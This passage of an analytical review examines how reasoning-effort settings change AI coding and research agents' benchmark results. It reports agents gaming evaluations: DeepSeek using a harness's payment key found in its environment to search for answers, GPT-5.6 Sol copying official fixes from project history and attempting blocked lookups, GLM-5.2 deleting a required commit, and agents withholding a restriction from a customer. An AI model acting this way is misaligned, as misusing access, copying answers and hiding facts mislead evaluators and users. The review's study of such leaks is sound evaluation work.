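The same set of runs supports different conclusions depending on which effort settings are compared. Comparing none with high leads to almost the same conclusion as the 2025 remark, that reasoning helps OpenAI's models and does nothing for Anthropic's. But from low to xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained more than two of the three GPT models did.

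The difference comes from how well Sonnet 5 did with reasoning off, when it solved 67 tasks, compared with 51 at low effort and 67 at xhigh. This is probably because Anthropic controls reasoning and effort separately. Sun and colleagues disabled Sonnet 5's reasoning phase for "none" and set an effort level only when reasoning was on. Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort, so "none" probably meant high effort without a reasoning phase. Moving from none to low would then have turned reasoning on and cut effort at the same time. Comparing none with high would isolate the effect of the reasoning phase, which did not improve results on these tasks.

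This can't fully explain the dip, because two other models, which Sun and colleagues controlled through a single effort value, also had one. Inkling solved 38 tasks with reasoning off and 28 at low effort, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 58 with reasoning off and 50 at low effort. The three GPT models and GLM-5.2 all improved as soon as reasoning was on.

The mathematics results hint at why Claude might manage without a separate reasoning phase. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with ten attempts each and no tools, Sonnet 5 got 79.7% right with reasoning off, while the GPT-5.6 models got between 7.3% and 55.3% under the same conditions. At high effort, all four models exceeded 92%. A model is unlikely to solve four fifths of these problems without working them out somewhere, so Sonnet 5 probably did so in its visible answer. That fits the idea that Claude models reason more in visible text, though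 the scores alone don't prove it.

In a smaller test, reasoning made little or no difference for two models. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) introduces a small cybersecurity model and compares it with larger ones on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges split into 171 subtasks. Each model had one attempt and five steps per subtask. With extended thinking off, Mistral Large 4 solved 54.4% of subtasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2%. Turning thinking on changed each result by at most one subtask.

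Five steps leave an agent little chance to act on a better plan, so the result may reflect the step limit more than the effect of reasoning. The Claude half of the result is also hard to interpret because reasoning can't be turned off in Opus 5.5, so the model may have reasoned in both conditions.

### Low effort against high

FutureSearch's headline, that Anthropic is the only frontier lab whose models gain from more reasoning, rests on small differences. With about 150 tasks, GPT-5's loss of 1.5 percentage points equals the full score on a little over two tasks, and Opus 4.6's gain of 1.9 points equals nearly three. FutureSearch published no error bars with these scores. Its earlier post described GPT-5's loss as a "3-point accuracy penalty", but the loss was 1.5 points, which is 3% of the score. Sonnet 4.6's gain of 4.5 points is the largest change in the set and the hardest to dismiss.

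At high effort, the Claude models Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly the same (54.8%, 55.0% and 54.9%). At low effort, Opus 4.5 scored 54.9% and the two newer models scored less. The 4.6 models' gains from high effort can therefore be described equally well as weaker performance at low effort. FutureSearch suggests instead that the new generation makes better use of extra reasoning.

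Costs and running times support the idea that the low setting changed. At low effort, Opus 4.6 took an estimated 73 seconds per task, less than half of Opus 4.5's 159. Going from low to high effort multiplied Opus 4.6's cost by 2.3 and its time by 2.5. For Opus 4.5, the same step multiplied the cost by 1.5 and made the runs slightly shorter. Because the setting had a larger range in Opus 4.6, comparing low with high effort had a larger effect to detect.

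Higher effort doesn't always improve results. Gemini 3 Flash cost almost three times as much and took nearly twice as long at high effort, yet scored 2 points lower than at low effort. FutureSearch's explanation is that models that reason more during web research second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources.

The best evidence comparing low and high effort in software work comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Its developers published four runs per task at each effort level, and Sun and colleagues used those runs to calculate how often a model succeeds within two attempts at the same level.

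| Model | Low effort | Xhigh effort | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 70.6% | +67.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 72.0% | +37.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 79.9% | +20.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 64.2% | +20.4 |

Every model gains a lot here. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gain nearly the same amount, while the gains of the three GPT models differ by as much as 47 points, so an average for the GPT family would not describe any of them well.

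Higher effort was expensive for both labs' models. When a model made a second attempt only after failing the first, higher effort raised Sonnet 5's average cost per task from $3.81 to $17.61 and Sol's from $1.69 to $6.04.

### From the default to the maximum

The GPT models made large gains on the Fizzy features and the Claude models made small ones, but the GPT models started from a lower effort setting. OpenAI's and Google's models and Muse Spark started at medium, while Anthropic's, xAI's and DeepSeek's models started at high.

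Grouping the models by starting effort level separates large gains from small ones about as well as grouping them by lab. The four models that started at high gained between 0 and 7 points. Four of the five that started at medium gained between 10 and 27 points, and one of those four, Muse Spark, is not an OpenAI model. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, went only from medium to high. GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 run at max by default, so they had no second setting to compare.

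Kryukov and colleagues also measured how much extra reasoning the higher setting produced. OpenAI's models used roughly 3 to 8 times as many reasoning tokens per step. Claude Opus 5 used about 60% more, Grok 25% more and Gemini 3% more. Gemini's increase was so small that its three lost runs provide almost no evidence about the effect of more reasoning. All three were on requests that it had solved in only two of three attempts at medium effort.

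The Terminal-Bench results suggest that if the GPT models had started at high, as the Claude models did, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra would have shown no gain from more effort, but Luna would have. Between medium and high, Sol gained eight tasks and Terra five. Between high and xhigh, Sol lost three and Terra gained none. Luna gained nine tasks at high and another seven at xhigh. A fair comparison needs Fizzy results for GPT models at high or for Claude models at medium, but no one has published them.

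Claude Fable 5.1 solved 19 of the 60 runs at both settings, even though at max the total cost rose from $548 to $1,146 and the median run time from 23 to 45 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's cost also more than doubled, from $150 to $398, but it solved 11 more runs. Because Fable did more work at max, its lack of improvement can't be explained by a setting that hardly changed the model's behavior. Fable may have already reached the point at the lower setting where more effort stops helping.

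### Gains that came from finding the answer

In the first round on Fizzy, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appeared to gain more than almost any other model, from 7 solved runs at its default to 22 at max. When Kryukov and colleagues read the runs, they saw that the model had found the key the harness used to pay for its own requests. In 22 of the 60 runs at max, it used the key to have another model search the web for Fizzy's source code, and those runs produced 14 of its 22 successes. After the testers removed the key and locked down the test environment, DeepSeek solved 7 runs at the default and 10 at max.

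Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in SWE-Bench Pro. The original test environments contain the project's history, which can include the official fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that fix far more often at high effort than at low effort. They removed the history, restricted network access, and reran the same 44 tasks. The changes from the lowest setting with reasoning to the highest setting tested were as follows.

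| Model | Effort contrast | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low to xhigh | 17 to 37 | 21 to 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low to xhigh | 25 to 32 | 22 to 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low to xhigh | 27 to 34 | 26 to 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low to xhigh | 24 to 35 | 25 to 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low to max | 26 to 37 | 24 to 32 |
| Inkling | low to max | 8 to 29 | 11 to 24 |
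| Kimi K3 | low to max | 29 to 41 | 24 to 31 |
| GLM-5.2 | high to max | 29 to 31 | 24 to 19 |

All eight models gained from higher effort in the original version. In the corrected version, Sol gained nothing, Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 lost a few tasks, and Luna's gain fell from 20 tasks to 4. The three open-weight models that started at low effort kept more than half of their gains. Ranking the models by the effect of higher effort therefore gives a different order in each version, with Luna near the top in the original and in the middle in the corrected one.

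The corrected results probably understate some gains. The benchmark counts a repair as failed if the run cost more than $5, even when the code passes the tests, and expensive settings are more likely to exceed that limit. With 44 tasks and one run each, a change of three or four tasks may be luck.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model can solve more tasks in total at high effort and still fail some that it solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

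Single-answer tests show the same thing on a smaller scale. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low. It gained 21 questions and lost five, failing all four attempts at medium on each of those five.

An agent may solve a task at low effort and fail it at high effort by chance, even if the extra reasoning did no harm. If its chance of success is 70% at both settings, this will happen in 21% of pairs of single runs. Sun and colleagues therefore don't claim that the chance of success fell on any of these tasks.

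In the DeepSWE runs, a task counted as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task between each pair of neighboring settings. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh, and GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost 8 between high and max. The researchers say these losses occur at rates comparable to chance.

Lost tasks matter to a user even when they are due to chance, because a second attempt can recover them. Sun and colleagues calculated what would happen if an agent started at its lowest reasoning level and moved to the highest only after failing an outside check. For every model and benchmark, this would have solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. Kimi K3's score on Terminal-Bench would have risen from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost.

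The comparison gives the two-step method an advantage, because it gets a second attempt and the fixed setting gets only one. When the researchers gave both methods two attempts on DeepSWE, staying at high effort solved more tasks and cost more. The two-step method also needs a reliable way to tell that the first attempt failed, which many users don't have.

### Failures that more effort did not fix

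Some failures hardly depend on the effort setting. Fable 5.1 failed the same checks on the same Fizzy requests at max effort as at high. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept failing at the same points on 16 of the 20 requests.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, found this pattern in both Claude and GPT-5 models. They tested nine models with the same harness on 88 reverse engineering challenges, in which an agent receives a compiled program without its source code and must work out a hidden string. They divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file to producing the string, to find where each run went wrong.

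On hard challenges, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but then got stuck working out what it did. Few of these failures became successes with more reasoning effort, a larger budget or more persistence. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. The finding covers only challenges the agents had failed, so it doesn't show how many solved challenges they would fail at a higher effort setting.

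On easy tasks, a total score can miss a gain because there is little room left to improve. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) examines 90 runs in which agents built the same application, a shared board for team reviews, from one specification. The runs covered several model generations, two harnesses and two effort levels. Frontier models scored near the maximum of 42 points, while a cheap local model scored between 24 and 37.

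The study attributes getting the application right the first time to effort rather than to an added testing tool. Users would notice this benefit even if the final scores were alike. However, the study was observational and covered only one application, so it is weaker evidence about effort than a test that changes only the effort setting.

### What recurs and what flips

Raising effort from a low or medium setting usually helped on coding tasks, whichever lab built the model. On Terminal-Bench, six of the seven models tested at low effort solved more tasks at their top setting, and Kimi K3 was the exception. Raising effort beyond high helped much less.

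Weaker models also tended to gain more than stronger ones in the same generation. Luna, the weakest GPT-5.6 model at low effort, gained more than Sol on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and Fizzy. Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Opus 4.6 on web research. This may simply be because a model that fails most tasks at low effort has more room to improve. GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the best default score on Fizzy and still gained 18 points.

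The clearest change between generations is from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, because FutureSearch ran both on the same tasks. The apparent change in the GPT family is harder to interpret. GPT-5 did slightly worse at higher effort, while GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 did much better. But GPT-5 was tested on web research and the later models on coding, so either the generation or the task could explain the difference.

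More effort can also help a model on one coding benchmark and hurt it on another. Kimi K3 solved four fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench at max effort than at low, but seven more on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. GLM-5.2 solved five fewer tasks on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro at max effort than at high, but its success rate within two attempts on DeepSWE rose from 52.7% to 61.5%.

By contrast, raising effort from low to xhigh had similar effects on two models from rival labs. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both improved on Terminal-Bench, and each gained about 20 points on DeepSWE, but neither improved on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

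## How extra reasoning changes what an agent does

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could each gain 20 points from higher effort for different reasons. One agent may catch more of its own mistakes, while another finds a copy of the answer or works for longer. These differences would show up in the trajectories but not in the success rates. Researchers have measured several of these behaviors, mostly in different models, so a behavior found in one family may not occur in another.

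### Reasoning just before an action

Reasoning can make an agent's next action depend on what has just happened. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agents had to respect locks in a changing environment, so a command that was allowed earlier could later break the rules. The study separated the reasoning a model wrote before each action from older reasoning that stayed in the prompt.

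Most of the reduction in rule-breaking commands came from the fresh reasoning. Agents that had only their old notes hardly reacted when a later event made a note wrong. Neither irrelevant filler text nor an accurate table of the current state helped in the same way.

The researchers also gave agents reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value. The agents acted on that reasoning even where it contradicted their own history. So in these two models, the reasoning text affects the agent's actions, and more reasoning can help or, when it is mistaken, lead the agent to act wrongly.

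### More actions and higher costs

Higher effort also makes current coding agents take more actions. Badertdinov and Golubev (*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, 2026) wrote a program that sorts tool calls into categories such as searching, reading and editing. They ran it on 143,209 trajectories, including runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at four effort settings on the same 110 software tasks.

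| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 31.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 54.4 |
| Share that read files | 23.2% | 24.3% | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| Share that change files | 19.9% | 18.0% | 17.1% | 15.4% |
| Share that inspect the state of the project | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

These shares imply that Opus 4.8 changed files about six times per run at low effort and about eight times at xhigh. It used nearly 13 of the 23 additional actions to explore or read the project. The number of actions after its last useful edit or passing test fell slightly, so the rest were not unproductive work at the end of the run.

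GPT-5.5 also took more actions at higher effort, going from 24.2 at medium to 43.4 at xhigh. That is a 79% increase, compared with 53% for Opus 4.8 between the same settings. However, GPT-5.5 ran in a generic harness and Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own, so the gap can't be attributed to the model family.

Longer runs cost more because every step resends the accumulated history. Sun and colleagues measured this on software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting. From low to xhigh effort, the average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls, and its cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input, mostly resent history, accounted for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost, and reasoning tokens made up at most 15% where they were recorded.

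This extra spending did not raise scores, because low effort already solved these tasks. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. The user's time can cost even more. When Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, the cost of Sol's xhigh runs rose from $1.24 to $4.62 per repair. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, so it overestimates the cost for anyone who leaves agents running in the background.

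### Checking the work

Much of the additional activity is checking. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in runs on 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 repairs from the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, with each model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. They counted the steps in which an agent planned a check, ran one, or confirmed that a result was as expected.

On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at higher effort. This held for tasks they passed at both settings and for tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed both times and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed both times.

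Tasks in these two groups had the same outcome at both settings, so the additional checks can't have changed it. Checking may still help on other tasks, because any task where a check turned a failure into a success would be in neither group. The comparison therefore shows that agents check more whether or not the checks help, but it can't be used to estimate how often they help.

Badertdinov and Golubev found a similar change in Opus 4.8. It inspected the project after its last edit, for example by listing what it had changed, in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at xhigh.

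An agent can check only what it thinks the task requires, while the grader applies tests that the agent may never see. Sun and colleagues give two examples from Terminal-Bench:

- In dna-insert, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output satisfied a numerical constraint. The grader rejected the output on that very constraint, although the low-effort run passed. An agent that calculates a number differently from the grader can repeat its check many times and get the same false reassurance.
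- In sanitize-git-repo, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. Its max-effort run did more checking but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a commit (a saved version) that the grader required it to keep. The lower-effort run passed. Checking that the repository is clean doesn't reveal that something else has gone missing.

The most obvious way for a coding agent to check its work is to run tests, but the benefit is hard to detect. In *TensorBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on a framework for numerical computing, only 33 of Claude 4.7's 129 successful runs used pytest, the standard Python testing tool. For each agent, runs that used pytest succeeded about as often as runs that didn't. However, agents may run tests more often when they are having trouble with a task, which would hide a real benefit. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare runs on the same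 tasks with testing allowed and with testing forbidden.

### Acting in place of reasoning

An agent with its reasoning turned off can compensate by acting more. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 model calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort. Its input cost rose twelvefold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task, which far exceeded the savings on reasoning tokens.

This substitution makes reasoning look less valuable than it is. Suppose a model limited to six calls solves 40% of tasks without reasoning and 70% with it, a 30-point difference. If the limit is removed, the model without reasoning makes 20 calls, learns by trial and error some of what it could have worked out by reasoning, and solves 60%. With reasoning, it still needs only six calls and solves 70%. The measured effect of reasoning falls to 10 points, although reasoning contributes as much per call as before.

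Both numbers in this invented example are correct, but they have different uses. A buyer choosing a setting needs the 10-point figure and the cost of 20 calls, while the 30-point figure measures what reasoning contributes when the number of actions is held fixed.

The Luna figures come only from tasks that it solved at every setting, so they show that substitution can succeed but not how often it does. Luna still solved far fewer Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off, so substitution clearly has limits. Claude Sonnet 5's score on Terminal-Bench did not drop with reasoning off, either because it was better at trial and error or because it reasoned in its visible text. Comparing its number of calls and the length of its messages with reasoning off and at high effort would help distinguish these explanations.

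### Finding the answer

Agents also search more at higher effort, and sometimes they find the solution itself. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

For example, one of these runs involved a repair to Open Library, an online book catalogue. With reasoning off, Sol read the code, fixed the fault and finished in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work but then searched the project's full history and found the official repair. It overwrote its own file with the official version, ran the tests that came with it and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. This took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both runs passed, so the scores don't show that the second one copied its answer.

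A little arithmetic shows how such lookups can produce an effort effect. Let $f$ be the share of tasks on which the agent reads the repair, $s_{\text{read}}$ its success rate on those tasks, and $s_{\text{own}}$ its success rate on the others. Its overall success rate is

$$S = f\, s_{\text{read}} + (1 - f)\, s_{\text{own}}$$

In the corrected version, Sol solved 59.1% of the tasks at both low and xhigh effort, so 59% is a fair value for $s_{\text{own}}$. If Sol passes 83% of the tasks on which it reads the repair, raising $f$ from 15.9% to 75.0% lifts the overall rate from 63% to 77%, even though the agent is no better at repairing software. Sol's actual scores in the original version were 61.4% and 77.3%. The 83% was chosen to fit these scores, and the formula doesn't account for agents possibly looking up the harder tasks more often. Still, the calculation shows that better access to answers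 could explain the whole gain.

Closing the leak therefore lowered Sol's score by 18 points at xhigh effort but only 2 at low effort. Other families depended on the leak too. At their highest settings, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower in the corrected version, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost the most. The network restrictions may also have blocked access to legitimate material such as documentation, so copied answers may not account for all the lost points.

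Despite the restrictions, Sol tried to find answers online on 9.1% of the corrected tasks at low effort and on 68.2% at xhigh. The environment refused these attempts. So even when a benchmark blocks lookups, the high-effort agent still spends money attempting them.

Searching can also replace reasoning when there is no answer to copy. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names, so they had to experiment to learn what each one did. In one version, some tools exchanged names between tasks. An agent could use the old names to work out the new arrangement without testing every tool. For example, if the file reader's old name now runs the network tester, the agent can try the network tester's old name next, and continue in this way until it finds the file reader.

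Agents with higher reasoning settings completed more of these tasks without discovering the chain, mainly because they tried more tools. These successes are genuine, unlike a copied repair, but they depend on having enough actions to try everything. The same agent would gain much less from extra reasoning in a system with thousands of tools or a penalty for wrong guesses.

### Reasoning in place of acting

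In early 2025, researchers were worried about the opposite problem, agents that reasoned when they should have acted. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents that repaired software in SWE-bench Verified. They defined overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to get or use feedback from the environment. Three patterns recurred:

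- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. One agent wrote about 20 planning steps for a new command option and then declared the task finished.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent stops because it has convinced itself that the task is done or impossible. One gave up as soon as it got an error for a missing file.

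Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the repair had passed. A score of 0 to 3 meant that the agent consistently interacted with its environment, and 8 to 10 meant that it relied entirely on its own reasoning. The instructions gave a score of 0 to an agent that kept applying the same failed fix, because it waited for feedback each time, and a 10 to an agent that announced success without applying its fix.

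"The Danger of Overthinking" scores AI agents' attempts to fix software issues from 0 to 10, with higher scores for agents that rely more on internal reasoning instead of interacting with their environment. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Among the reasoning models, each additional point in a model's average score was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the share of issues it solved. The abstract reports 4,018 attempts in total, while the results section reports 3,908.

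This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that quits without applying a fix gets a high overthinking score and also fails the task, so part of the link is built into the scoring. The correlation is also across different models, and a weak model may both overthink and fail because it doesn't understand the code. Four experts rated 20 trajectories to validate the scores, but the published comparison with the automatic scores covers only four model averages.

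A second, more convincing test compared runs of the same model. Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 twice on each issue at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This raised the share of solved issues from 21.0% to 27.3%. The score therefore helps identify the better run, even if overthinking didn't cause the failures.

The study also compared effort settings. Contrary to what its title suggests, o1 overthought slightly less and solved more issues at high effort, where it used more reasoning tokens. At that setting it solved 29.1% of the issues and averaged 2.43 on the overthinking scale, compared with 2.77 at low effort. (The text gives the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages differ by 14%.) The way the agent called its tools mattered much more. When o1 used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls, its overthinking score fell to 1.05 and it solved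 47.7% of the issues.

Later models still show some of these patterns, but the leading coding agents seem less prone to analysis paralysis, where an agent plans instead of acting. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for example, take many more actions at higher effort.

The evidence for premature disengagement, where an agent stops based on its own reasoning instead of checking, has held up relatively well. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that, with thinking on, decided an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. In another case, the agent did a calculation without running code and gave a confident wrong answer, while the version without thinking correctly ran code. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often thinking causes such failures.

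Agents may still do something like rogue actions as part of their normal working style. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild whole programs from scratch, GPT-5.4 typically wrote 96% of its code in a single turn, while Claude models alternated between writing code and testing how the original program behaved. Writing everything at once isn't an error in itself, but it gives the agent fewer chances to use feedback to correct a wrong assumption. None of these later studies used the 0-to-10 scale, so they can't show how much overthinking has declined since 2025.

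### Telling the user less

In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that agents made to think before each step gave users less information. The study covered seven models and three sets of tasks, in which agents handled shop orders, changed airline bookings or operated a phone for a simulated user.

One customer wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose from another order, but only if she could cancel the hose alone. The shop allowed her to cancel only the whole order. Without the thinking step, the agent told her so and she kept the order. With the thinking step, the agent asked her to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the restriction. She agreed, and the task failed. The agent had access to the same facts in both runs.

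In the main experiment, "thinking" meant calling a special "think" function, which the instructions required before every message or action. It did not mean the effort setting. This requirement lowered the success rate of all six models tested on the shop tasks and of five of the six on the airline tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 fell from 50% to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58% to 20%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 54% to 58%.

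In a gentler version of the experiment, the agent wrote a thought as ordinary text before each action. Five of seven models improved on the airline tasks, but four of seven got worse on the shop tasks. Some of the harm in the main experiment may therefore come from the compulsory function call rather than from thinking itself.

Most models' messages became less informative with the thinking step. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.24 long replies per task without it and 0.40 with it. GPT-4.1 counted the separate pieces of information in each reply, and a human checked 20 of DeepSeek's runs. Both counts fell with thinking, but the human's fell less, from 47.1 to 37.8 items per run, compared with 47.8 to 32.5 for GPT-4.1.

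Writing fewer long replies doesn't explain the largest loss, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost as many long replies with the thinking step as without it, yet its success rate fell the most. The number of long replies barely changed for GPT-5 either. Something else must have gone wrong for these two models, perhaps difficulty with the required function call.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues instructed agents to interact actively with the user and disclose as much information as possible. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 64.0% to 67.0% on the shop tasks and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 52% to 56% on the airline tasks. There were 50 airline tasks, so DeepSeek's gain amounts to two more successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.6 points on the shop tasks and none on the airline tasks. The researchers tried the instruction only on agents without the thinking step, so it's still unknown whether it would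 undo the harm.

The same mechanism might explain why higher effort lowered the scores of two Claude models and o4-mini on airline tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. That is a guess, but one could test it by counting what the agents told their customers in those runs.

### Deciding when to stop

Agents usually choose when to stop. In *ProgramBench*, nine models submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of 1,800 runs. If reasoning effort changes when an agent stops, it can change the result without improving any single step.

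Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observed this on a very long task in *Singularity-Bench*. The agent had 12 hours and four high-end GPUs to build software that serves a large language model to many users at once. Its score was the simulated income per GPU-hour from the requests its software completed. SGLang, an established program for the same job, earned $8.18.

The researchers told the agents to use all the time available, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped early in each of its four runs below max effort. The table gives a limit for incomes that the researchers ranked without publishing the amounts.

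| Opus 5.5's effort setting | Hours worked | Income per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.8 | under $7.31 |
| Medium | 9.4 | $11.07 |
| High | 7.2 | $7.31 |
| Xhigh | 10.9 | over $11.07 |

Income rose with hours worked, not with the effort setting. The medium run worked over two hours longer than the high run and earned about 50% more. Its income was within 4% of the $11.52 that Opus 5.5 earned at max effort, at 65% of the cost. Raising the setting from low to xhigh increased reasoning from 477 to 722 thinking tokens per model call, but the total cost depended mostly on how long the agent kept working.

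There was only one run at each setting, and swapping the medium and high results would make income rise with effort at every step. Time also may not be the direct cause. The medium and xhigh runs both added speculative decoding, a technique in which the software drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. The high run didn't, and it's unclear whether it would have with two more hours.

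On the same task, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol generally worked until minutes before the deadline, so its effort setting could not change its working time much. The exception was its xhigh run, in which the model misjudged how much time had passed and stopped after 7.5 hours. Its income still varied widely, from $1.55 to $6.29 at the four lower settings and $9.70 at max, and Zhou and colleagues trace the differences to the designs it chose.

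## Which kinds of task gain from extra reasoning

Extra checking, searching and planning help on some tasks but not others, so the same model can gain a lot from reasoning on one test and nothing on another. If one evaluator tests Claude on reading and another tests GPT on logic, the results can look like a difference between model families even when reasoning would help both models equally on the same task.

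### Logic and reading on the LSAT

The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, has two kinds of question. Logical reasoning questions require analyzing a short argument, and reading comprehension questions are about a longer passage. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from ten past tests, with reasoning off and on. The gains in the table are calculated from unrounded scores.

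| Question type | Questions | GPT-5, off to on | Claude Opus 4, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 633 | 95.3% to 99.1% (+3.8) | 94.0% to 97.9% (+3.9) |
| Reading comprehension | 404 | 95.8% to 98.5% (+2.7) | 97.5% to 97.8% (+0.2) |
| All | 1,037 | 95.5% to 98.8% (+3.4) | 95.4% to 97.9% (+2.5) |

GPT-5 gained a net 35 questions and Claude a net 26. The two models improved almost equally in logic, where Claude gained 25 questions, so the gap comes from reading, where GPT-5 gained 11 and Claude gained one. Someone who saw only Claude's reading result (a gain of 0.2 points) and GPT-5's logic result (3.8 points) might conclude that reasoning helps only OpenAI's model.

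The order reversed on a newer test, published after both models' training data ended, with Claude gaining 7.8 points and GPT-5 gaining 5.2. That test has only 77 questions, so the gains amount to six more correct answers for Claude and four more for GPT-5.

### Four candidate moderators

Statisticians call a feature with which the size of an effect varies a moderator. The studies so far suggest four that belong to the task:

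- Difficulty for the model: a model that already solves nearly everything has little to gain, and a model with no chance of solving a task can't gain either.
- Reliance on stored knowledge: reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned.
- Availability of a check: a model that can test its answers can use extra reasoning to find and repair mistakes.
- Need for precise action: reasoning may help an agent decide what to do without helping it do so accurately.

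The effects of difficulty, feedback and task type are hard to test separately. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics, programming, office-style work in apps and command-line tasks. They warn that all three factors change together between these domains, so comparing domains can't isolate any one of them. The most useful experiments keep the questions the same and change one feature.

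### Difficulty for the model

Yang and colleagues gave models extra attempts or had them revise their answers, rather than changing an effort setting. But their formula for the gain from revision works for any two runs on the same tasks, including one at low effort and one at high:

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

Let $p$ be the share of tasks a model solves without extra reasoning, $r$ the share of its failures that become successes with extra reasoning, and $d$ the share of its successes that become failures. The number of solved tasks rises only if $p < r/(r+d)$. A model with a high starting score has more successes to lose than failures to fix.

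On the LSAT reading questions, for example, Claude missed 10 of 404 without reasoning. With reasoning, it got five of those right but missed four that it had previously answered correctly. That makes $r$ 0.5 and $d$ about 0.01, so the break-even starting score is about 98%, and Claude started at 97.5%. At the same rates of repair and loss, a starting score of 90% would have produced a gain of four points. Claude's tiny gain may therefore have more to do with its high starting score than with reading itself. The four losses may also be luck, since shuffling the answer choices alone changed Claude's outcome on 11 of the 1,037 questions.

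*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* covers the low end of the scale, testing two sizes of Qwen3 without tools. MuSiQue contains questions that require combining facts from several documents, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very hard academic questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking off to on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off to on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 18.3% to 36.7% | 21.7% to 45.0% |
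| GPQA Diamond | 44.9% to 50.0% | 53.5% to 61.1% |
| GAIA | 4.8% to 8.5% | 9.1% to 11.5% |
| MuSiQue | 4.0% to 6.0% | 7.5% to 9.0% |
| HLE | 3.0% to 1.5% | 1.0% to 2.5% |

Within one model family, using the same on-off switch, turning thinking on changes scores by anywhere from a few points in either direction to more than 20. HLE was too hard for both models, and each model's score there changed by three questions. But difficulty can't explain why both models gained far less on GPQA than on AIME, since they started near 50% on GPQA and had plenty of room to improve.

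### Reliance on stored knowledge

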